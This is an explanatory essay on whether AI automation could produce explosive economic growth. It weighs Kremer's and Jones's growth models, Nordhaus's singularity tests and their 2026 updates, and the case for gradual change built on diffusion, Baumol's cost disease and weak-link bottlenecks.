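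Modern countries use each other's inventions, so comparing them can't test the model. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was much richer than the more populous Zaire because it could make better use of technology from elsewhere. He therefore compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the model, although there were few such societies, and the larger ones may also have had better land.

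Kremer's simplest version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but he also considered Jones's research equation, which includes it. In the notation of the previous section, with *λ* = 1 and land's share at one third, population growth becomes proportional to *N*^(1−*β*/3). If *β* is 1, a population eight times as large grows four times as fast, instead of eight times as fast as in the simplest version. Growth stops accelerating only if *β* reaches 3, which would require ideas to get harder to find very quickly. The feedback is this strong because each improvement in technology supports many more inventors.

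### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s. If it had kept rising in proportion to population, it would have reached about 3% a year in the 1980s, but it was only 1.8%.

Kremer's fuller model can explain the change. Population adjusts slowly, so incomes rise when technology improves quickly enough. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. Better technology then raises incomes without adding many people, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors.

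Without that feedback, growth tends to settle at a steady rate. In Jones's equation with *λ* = 1, technology can keep growing at a constant rate only if the number of researchers grows at the same rate as *A*^*β*. Technology therefore grows at *n*/*β*, where *n* is the growth rate of the research population. If *n* is 1% a year and *β* is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year.

Davidson uses the same reasoning to explain why world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the last 150. For most of history, extra output led to more labour, more capital and better technology. After birth rates fell, it no longer led to more labour.

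### Workers an economy can build

AI could restore the loop by letting people turn output into workers again. Income would pay for computers and robots, which would produce more goods and ideas and therefore more income. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments for explosive growth, all of which depend on AI being a substitute for human labour that people can accumulate as they do machines.

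This new workforce could grow much faster than any human population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. The essay argues that once the AI total rivals the human one, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in less than ten years. That requires AI labour to keep growing rapidly after that point and to be a good substitute for human research.

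In a simple model of full automation, machines can do every job, so output is *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines, including computers and robots, and *A* is the yearly output per unit of machines. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. For example, if $3 of machines produces $1 of output a year, people reinvest a quarter of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 3.3% a year.

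Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. In this model machines do the workers' jobs too, so the gains don't shrink and growth can continue at 3.3% indefinitely. For growth to be explosive, at 30% a year with the same rate of reinvestment, $1 of machines would have to produce $1.40 of output a year, about four times as much as before. If machines wore out at 20% a year, as computers might, $1 of machines would have to produce $2. Full automation therefore gives exponential growth at a constant rate if technology stands still, and at a rising rate if technology improves.

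Now suppose the machines also do the research. Ignoring wear, and writing *c* for a constant, the two equations are

d*K*/d*t* = *sAK*

d*A*/d*t* = *cK*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Dividing the second by the first and integrating shows that *A* eventually becomes proportional to *K*^(*λ*/(1+*β*)), so that

d*K*/d*t* ∝ *K*^(1+*λ*/(1+*β*))

The exponent is above 1 for any positive *λ*, however quickly ideas get harder to find. With *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 3, *r* is only 0.25, so the software loop in the previous section would slow down sharply. In this model, growth still accelerates and reaches a mathematical singularity, because better technology also pays for more computers. The earlier model held the stock of computers fixed.

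The result depends on the strong assumptions that machines can do every job, people keep reinvesting the same share of output, and new machines start work immediately. Published models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, they show that AI able to automate research could raise growth rates or even cause a singularity under certain conditions. Full automation makes this possible. If some essential tasks still need people, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however quickly everything else improves.

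Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can effectively replace human labour in most or all tasks. If AI works alongside people without replacing them, the effect is usually much smaller. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, describes an earlier forecast that treated AI as a new factor of production complementing both labour and capital. It predicted that growth rates in developed countries would double by 2035, for example from 2% to 4%, which is still far below the threshold for explosive growth.

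*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) examines how an economy might get from partial to full automation. In its model, machines improve as they accumulate data. Each additional piece of data helps less than the last, but data doesn't wear out, and machines can fully replace people within a task once they are productive enough. Together with investment in more machines, these conditions make output infinite in a finite time. If machines couldn't fully replace people within tasks, the same improvement from data might not be enough.

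*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress in AI research. Efficiency gains let the same computers run more automated researchers, which the paper compares to population growth. Capability gains let AI take over more kinds of task. With efficiency gains alone, growth slows because people become the limiting factor in the tasks AI can't do. Capability gains alone can't sustain an explosion either, because the AI workforce doesn't grow. This resembles Kremer's account, in which faster progress required both new inventions and more inventors.

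### Nordhaus's seven tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in US data. He defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, which would double output in under four years. Rapid progress in computing doesn't guarantee such growth because, as he points out, digital output can't replace goods such as food.

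Nordhaus argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between two things when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of total spending grows, and its rapid progress raises overall growth. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks, and further progress in it eventually makes little difference to growth.

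Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital (computers, software and similar assets), and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth is unremarkable for decades but exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The owners of capital eventually receive almost all income, but total income grows so fast that wages are still rising by 200% a year by year 80.

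In 1965, the economist and computing pioneer Herbert Simon thought computers would be able to do anything people could, but he did not expect productivity to grow much faster. Nordhaus attributes this different conclusion partly to Simon's assumption that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant. That share should rise if machines can replace workers.

Nordhaus devised one test of consumer spending and six tests of production. Most of his data ended between 2012 and 2014.

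| What he measured | What should happen before a singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Goods with the fastest-falling prices take a rising share | They took a slightly falling share over 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Total factor productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth averaged 1.3% a year over 1949–2014 and was slightly slower after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | It rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year from 2000 | Positive, with a singularity around 2100 |
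| Price of capital goods relative to wages | It falls faster and faster | It fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital relative to output | It rises very quickly | It fell in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises towards 100% | Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, with a singularity over 100 years away |
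| Wages | Growth speeds up | Growth was 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus calculated the dates by extending the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the pace since 2000, the US would reach that point around 2100, give or take 20 years. His summary table gives a slightly later date, 100 years from the time of writing. He tentatively concluded that the singularity was "not near" and suggested repeating the tests as new data arrived.

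These dates are weaker evidence than the failed production tests. Nordhaus couldn't explain why capital's share was rising, and some of the increase may have come from housing or measurement problems. In the production tests, the measures moved in the wrong direction, a point the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* also makes. The evidence on spending was more mixed. Between 1990 and 2013, goods with falling prices tended to take a larger share of spending, but the pattern was weak enough that chance could explain it.

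Official statistics might miss some of the benefits of technology, especially free online services. Nordhaus estimated that the effect was very small, but two of his calculations seem to contain errors. He supposed that statisticians understated productivity growth by 10% a year for consumer technology, which made up about 2.5% of the economy. Those figures imply an effect on overall growth of 0.25 percentage points a year, but he reported 0.025. He also valued Americans' personal use of the internet at about $135 billion a year, but his stated assumptions imply about $400 billion. Even the corrected figures would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth, leaving it far below 20%. The two positive tests are largely unaffected by this problem because they use current prices.

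The larger weakness is that the tests use data on machines that couldn't do most human jobs. If AI becomes able to do those jobs, firms might replace workers much more readily than they did between 1960 and 2012. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence that an economic singularity wasn't under way by 2014, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a large advance in AI.

### The tests on data from 2024 to 2026

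Nobody appears to have published a complete rerun of Nordhaus's tests using data from 2024 to 2026. The closest equivalent is *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly. It includes three of the six indicators in the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital.

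The researchers model how each indicator behaved up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate the values it might have taken since if its trend had stopped in 2010. They count a recent value higher than 95% of the simulations as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence.

In the update of 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, correspond to the two tests that Nordhaus had found positive. The indicators for growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity were all neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

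The two strong results are less striking than their label suggests, because the researchers describe both as continuations of a historical upward trend. They deliberately count the persistence of an old trend as evidence, so a rise that began before modern AI can score as highly as a new one caused by it. In an earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, Trammell wrote that macroeconomic data still showed little sign of a rapid wave of automation.

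The lab left out Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because explosive growth could move that ratio up or down. Companies might build many machines before those machines raise output much, which would push the ratio up. But once growth took off, each machine might produce far more, which would push it down. In the simple model above, explosive growth with unchanged reinvestment requires each dollar of machines to produce several times as much. One of Nordhaus's five negative results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

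Other recent figures also show that productivity hasn't taken off. US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how intensively firms used their equipment and workers. A single year's figure can be noisy, but an economy approaching 20% or 30% growth should eventually produce very different figures.

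### How well the past supports the forecast

No one measured world output in ancient times. To estimate it, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1998), in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, multiplied Kremer's population figures by income per person. His income data began in 1820, so he had to estimate earlier incomes. In one version he assumed that incomes in Asia and Africa had stayed constant between 1500 and 1820, and in another he inferred incomes from population growth. Robin Hanson (2000), an economist who used DeLong's preferred series, notes that the relationship between income and population growth seems to hold for roughly 1850 to 1950. Applying it to the Stone Age is a large extrapolation.

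Testing Kremer's model against output data also risks circular reasoning. The model explains population growth, so an output series partly derived from population growth can't independently support it. Kremer avoids this problem by testing the model on population, but he then has to assume that population reflects the level of technology, which is itself part of the model he is testing.

The ancient population figures are uncertain too. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, which implies growth of 0.0045% a year. If there were 2 million people in 10,000 BC, growth was four times as fast, and if there were 8 million, the population shrank. Errors of this size could change the apparent pattern in prehistory, but they would barely affect the contrast with 2% growth in the 1960s. Kremer is therefore justified in saying there is little doubt that population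 growth has sped up.

The record gives less support to Kremer's claim that growth rises in proportion to population. His equation describes the broad direction of history much better than it predicts growth in any particular millennium. According to his table, population was growing by about 0.14% a year in 1000 BC, when there were 50 million people, and didn't grow faster than that until AD 1000. By then there were 265 million people, so a strictly proportional rule predicts growth above 0.7%, but the actual figure was 0.19%. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death then brought growth to a halt.

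A larger population may not have been the only cause of the acceleration. Property rights, schools and scientific institutions also changed over the same period. If those changes mattered most, adding AI workers might speed up growth less than the model predicts.

Even if Kremer is right about the past, the acceleration may not resume. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model to the long-run trend in world output without separating its causes. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that population growth may have driven the historical acceleration and won't do so again. The commenter also argued that slow periods tend to persist, so the recent decades of relatively steady growth should delay any forecast from the long-run trend by at least 20 to 40 years. This is a strong objection to simply extending the curve,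 a method that already failed once, when birth rates fell.

Proponents such as Davidson can reply that their argument depends on why growth accelerated. In their view, growth stopped accelerating when people could no longer turn output into more workers, and AI would let them do so again. The commenter's point about population fits this explanation. Commenters in the same discussion also noted that Nordhaus's tests are limited because they rely on a fairly short run of data and a more specific theory of how technology affects growth.

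This reply explains why growth might accelerate again, but we can't tell from history whether AI workers would have the same effect as human ones. Each new person in Kremer's model could eventually plough a field, nurse a patient or invent a tool. An AI system that could only write software would add much less. Nordhaus similarly says that a singularity would require AI to do everything people do, including reading bedtime stories and changing flat tyres.

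People would also have to build the new workforce quickly. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, but the copy needs computers and electricity, and physical work needs robots. If output per machine stayed the same, an economy growing by 30% a year would have to double its stock of factories, power stations and data centres every 2.6 years. Better technology could reduce that burden. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and argues that other resource needs could in theory fall as fast as output rises. But nobody has achieved anything close to computing's efficiency gains in producing steel, housing or food.

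## The case for large but gradual change

Some people expect AI to become extremely capable but don't expect a singularity. They think AI will change work and society as deeply as electricity did, but over several decades. One reason is that people and organisations take a long time to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. The other is that some tasks are hard to automate and slow down everything that depends on them. By the working definition in the first section, a change this slow wouldn't count as a singularity, even if it were irreversible.

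Either reason could hold even if the other is wrong. Firms might adopt AI very quickly but find that the tasks it can't do limit their output. Or AI might become able to do every task decades before hospitals, courts and factories reorganise to use it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team studying AI agents at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society by the same route as earlier powerful technologies, not that its effects will be minor, and they compare it to electricity and the Industrial Revolution. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they describe a long causal chain between better AI and any effect on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, so faster progress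 in the laboratory shortens only the first part of the chain.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages, using software as his example. First, models get better at writing code. Then companies turn them into products such as coding agents, early adopters learn which ways of using those products work well, and finally the whole industry reorganises. If AI could write ten million lines of reliable code, for instance, firms might have software made for each team instead of buying it, and there might be little left for software companies to do. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

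His main historical evidence is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and left everything else alone, which didn't work. Electricity paid off when they sent power wherever they needed it and arranged the building around the assembly line. During this 40-year transition, owners also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments had to write new labour laws.

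An AI system might help to plan such a reorganisation, which an electric motor couldn't do. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowest steps are those that need many people to agree. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier technology had already made those parts efficient. In law, where firms compete hard, both sides may simply produce more work.

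Their treatment of self-improving AI has shifted. In the guide, they considered it barely relevant, because an AI system can't remove an outside obstacle by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan made that condition prominent. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike those of the past. He still doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But someone could now accept the whole framework and also expect an intelligence explosion to make it stop applying.

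It's hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis before then. Narayanan and Kapoor call it almost tautological, decline to describe the world of 2035, and say that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind. The fourth stage is probably the clearest test. If several large industries reorganized around AI within a few years, the comparison with electricity would fail.

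### How much people use it

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI. It had spread faster than personal computers, which reached 20% of adults within three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, which cites these figures, put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to a 25% increase in output during the hours when people used AI.

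The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, quotes these figures in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* but also gives others that suggest fast adoption. In one survey, 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious institutions, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, as when doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

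Surveys differ on how many doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors in it used AI for something, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Counting everyone who has ever used a tool gives a much higher figure than counting a particular serious use, and neither figure measures how much more work the doctors got done.

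The use of reasoning models is another example that can support either side. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly see this as a sign of slow diffusion. But they also report that use rose dramatically when GPT-5, released in August 2025, began choosing the model automatically, so a change to a product can remove an obstacle to adoption almost at once.

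All these numbers describe systems that companies have since replaced. The AI Futures Project called a year-old study "already obsolete", and wrote that its own adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. This is a strong objection to any estimate of AI's abilities based on old experiments. It is weaker against Narayanan's claim about the fourth stage, since he expects reorganisation to take decades however good the models become.

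### Short bursts in different places

In November 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith questioned on his blog Noahpinion why anyone should expect smoothly improving AI to produce smoothly rising output. He argues that a technology does little for an industry until it becomes useful enough to be worth adopting, and that productivity in that industry then rises very quickly for a short time. He cites studies that found this pattern for electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls the results "little local Singularities".

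The effect on the whole economy depends on timing. If forty industries of equal size each double their productivity once, one after another over forty years, output grows by an average of about 1.7% a year. If they all do so in the same five years, it grows by about 15% a year. Past technologies reached different industries at different times, but a general AI system might become useful to many of them at once.

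Smith expects AI to surpass people in most fields within relatively few years, even without an intelligence explosion, and thinks it can probably master robotics with current methods. The bursts he describes are therefore consistent with gradual change only if something spreads them out over time.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) agree that the effect of many innovations on productivity growth fades once everyone who wants them has them. But they say the effect lasts much longer for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and for inventions that improve the process of invention itself.

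### Baumol's cost disease

The other half of the case is about tasks that AI can't speed up. In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. Factory workers produce far more than they used to and earn far more. Orchestras have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will take other jobs, so concerts become more and more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Spending and labour shift from the activities that improve fastest to those that hardly improve, which come to dominate the economy.

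Suppose a building company has 100 workers, 20 who design houses and 80 who build them, and every house needs one design. If AI doubles the designers' productivity, ten designers can do the work of twenty, so 90 workers can produce as many houses as 100 did before. Once the company has divided the ten spare workers between designing and building in the right proportion, output rises by about 11% (100/90).

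A second doubling adds only 6%, and a third adds 3%, because fewer people are left in design each time. If AI made designs instant and free, all 100 workers could build instead of 80, for a one-time gain in output of 25%. That is less than a single year of explosive growth would add, and spread over twenty years it comes to about 1.1% a year. If the designers couldn't or wouldn't become builders, output wouldn't rise, because the extra designs would go unused.

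The result depends on the fixed proportions. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford researcher makes a similar point about manufacturing, law and banking, which together make up roughly 20% of the British and American economies. He calculates that doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20%. That figure is right if people want twice as much of these goods and services at today's prices. If they want them only in proportion to everything else, the gain is 11%, as in the example.

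### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used similar reasoning to estimate AI's effect on the American economy over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving in that work. For the building company, this method gives 20% times a 50% saving, or 10%, close to the exact answer of 11%.

Acemoglu began with research suggesting that AI could eventually do or assist with about 20% of tasks. He estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He used early experiments with language models to estimate that AI would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two figures gave a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

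Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures the same year. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Aghion and Bunel calculated an effect of 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. The method multiplies two numbers, so slightly more than tripling each one raises the result about tenfold.

Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It relied on experiments with early models and assumed that only a small share of tasks would be worth automating by the early 2030s. It also counted only the savings from doing existing work more cheaply and left out any effect of AI on the pace of invention, which proponents of explosive growth expect to produce most of the gain.

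### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose research equation appeared earlier, accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti expect that tasks which depend on people will delay its effects. They call these tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The standard example of a weak link is the rubber seal that failed in cold weather and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode in 1986.

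History gives some support to the case for gradual change. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived without changing that rate for long. As Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), people now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

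Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and everything else stayed as it was. If those tasks account for a share *s* of total spending, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

where *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is the measure that Nordhaus used for computing and other goods, applied here to the steps of production. When *σ* is near zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, and when it reaches 1, infinite output of a single task is enough to make total output infinite.

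Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. With *σ* at 0.5, making software free and unlimited would raise output by 2%. Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. With *σ* at 0.3, the value they prefer, making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. With *σ* at 0.5, the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75, output would more than triple. The argument therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which economists can't measure directly for tasks AI has yet to transform.

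These results also assume that nobody changes jobs. If the people and equipment that AI replaced all moved to the remaining tasks, and were as productive there as those already doing them, output would rise by about 78% instead of less than a fifth. With real retraining, the increase would fall somewhere in between, because an accountant might become a competent electrician but would need time to learn the work.

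For longer forecasts, Jones and Tonetti used past data to build a model in which people and machines do move between tasks, and automation also speeds up research. They estimate that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement almost disappears.

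In their main simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and growth rises very gradually, to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income reaches a mathematical singularity before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But this simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, which is about twice the long-run rate and much faster than the economy is growing now.

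So even the work of the best-known defenders of the weak-links argument doesn't rule out explosive growth. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly", and suggested that the changes might take 30 years instead of 5. He also warned that the dangers could come sooner than the benefits. Someone could use an AI system that was brilliant only at software to attack the financial system, long before AI could run a construction site.

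### The share that AI can't do

Critics of the gradual view mostly accept the arithmetic of bottlenecks but reject the assumption that the bottlenecks stay the same. The building company example assumes that AI affects 20% of the work and never any more. If AI also took over the construction work, a little each year, the result would be very different. The table assumes that AI does its tasks at no cost, that the people it replaces all move to the remaining tasks, and that firms need every task in fixed proportions.

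| Share of the original work that people still do | Output compared with the start | Growth from automating one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 11% |
| 5% | 20 | 25% |
| 4% | 25 | 33% |

Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth accelerates even when automation proceeds at a constant pace, because each percentage point of tasks automated is a larger share of the tasks that remain. They consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, because automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks.

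The same table can support Jones, depending on how fast automation proceeds and whether the last few per cent of work can be automated. If automation advances by one percentage point a year, growth stays below 30% for 96 years. At five points a year, growth passes 30% in the seventeenth year. If 5% of the work always needed people, output would stop growing at twenty times its original level, which an economy growing by 2% a year reaches in about 150 years.

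Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that automation will be slow if the hardest tasks need far more computing power and data than the first ones that make a difference to the economy. If they need only a little more, one wave of investment could cover nearly all of them. Nobody has measured this gap, which helps to explain why forecasts differ so much. Bayesian Investor, responding to Jones and Tonetti in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than they are willing to imagine.

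Robots would have to do much of the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Rewiring is mainly a problem of skill and dexterity, which better robots might solve. But people may still want a human to teach kindergarten, care for patients or play professional sport, whatever a machine can do. Land and natural resources are another limit. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) points out that AI can supply endless entertainment but can't create more land.

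Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that machines learn slowly in the physical world. Developers had to improve the cars in stages, since mistakes on the road can kill people, and the process took more than two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so driving itself doesn't require twenty years of practice. It thinks progress was slow because AI systems need far more examples than people do, and that this could change. It admits that industry will be harder to automate than office work, because someone has to build the robots and refit the factories, but it doesn't think this will stop automation.

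## The case that falling productivity growth matters more

Some economists worry less about explosive growth than about growth that has been too slow for most of the past fifty years. People often confuse two facts behind this worry. Since the early 1970s, output per hour in rich countries has usually grown more slowly than in the decades after the Second World War. Research productivity has also fallen, meaning that each researcher now adds less to percentage growth than before.

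The fall in research productivity may help explain the slowdown, but either can happen without the other. If a country doubles its number of scientists and each becomes half as effective, research productivity falls while technology keeps improving at the same rate.

### Output per hour since the 1940s

The American figures below cover businesses outside farming, which make up about three quarters of the economy. Rates up to 2005 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. The last two come from the bureau's November 2026 release, as described in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

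| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 1973–1979 | 1.2% | 58 |
| 1979–1990 | 1.4% | 50 |
| 1990–1995 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 2000–2005 | 3.0% | 23 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 32 |

American productivity growth slowed around 1973, recovered for about ten years from 1995, and slowed again. Since 2019 it has been close to its post-1947 average of 2.1% a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), but still well below the rate before 1973. If that earlier rate had continued, Americans would now produce over 50% more per hour of work.

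Productivity growth has been falling for longer in Britain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that British output per hour grew by about 3% a year between 1950 and 1973, and by a little over 2% a year in the following decades. News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) reports official average growth of 1.3% a year from 1997 to 2024. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 average, or about 1.2% growth a year. It was 2.5% higher than a year earlier, partly because people worked 0.5% fewer hours.

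These averages depend on how statisticians count hours worked. In November 2026, Britain's statistics office adopted a new method that raised average growth since 1997 from 1.1% to 1.3%, with no change in the output figures. That correction is significant when growth is so slow, but it is much too small to close the gap with the 1950s and 1960s.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on research productivity comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so a laboratory that spends more on equipment counts as having more researchers even if it hires nobody.

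Moore's law is their clearest example. Transistor density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper. At that rate, it halves every ten years.

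Bloom and colleagues compare growth in total factor productivity across the American economy with research effort since the 1930s. Effort rose by a factor of 23, and research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the increase in effort, because growth itself fell only by a factor of about 1.8 (41/23). Without a growing research workforce, growth would have slowed far more. They estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

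Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth per researcher is the right benchmark. If a laboratory adds ten units to a technology every year, that is 10% growth when the technology is at 100 units but only 1% when it is at 1,000. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the laboratory has become ten times less productive, even though it still adds ten units a year.

The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a modern chip adds billions, while doubling it in the early 1970s added only thousands, so each researcher today adds far more. But living standards also grow in percentages. If keeping them growing at 2% a year takes ever more researchers, growth is getting harder to sustain, whatever people call the trend.

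### Why growth slowed

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great inventions came only once. Between 1870 and 1970, most American homes gained electric light, running water and indoor toilets, while cars replaced horses and, later, aircraft replaced steamships. Running water freed households from carrying water from a well, but that gain can't be repeated. Gordon thinks computers changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information. He adds that an ageing population, slower progress in education, rising inequality and government debt also hold back growth.

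Gordon forecast that American output per hour would grow by only about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. His measure covers the whole economy, so it isn't quite comparable with the business figures above. Even so, growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than he expected, though the forecast period has fourteen years left.

Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, made a related argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He wrote that the United States had already picked its "low-hanging fruit": free land, major technologies ready to exploit, and many bright children with little schooling. Sending a clever farm child to school for the first time raises output more than giving a graduate another degree. Unlike Gordon, Cowen expected new technology to end the stagnation eventually.

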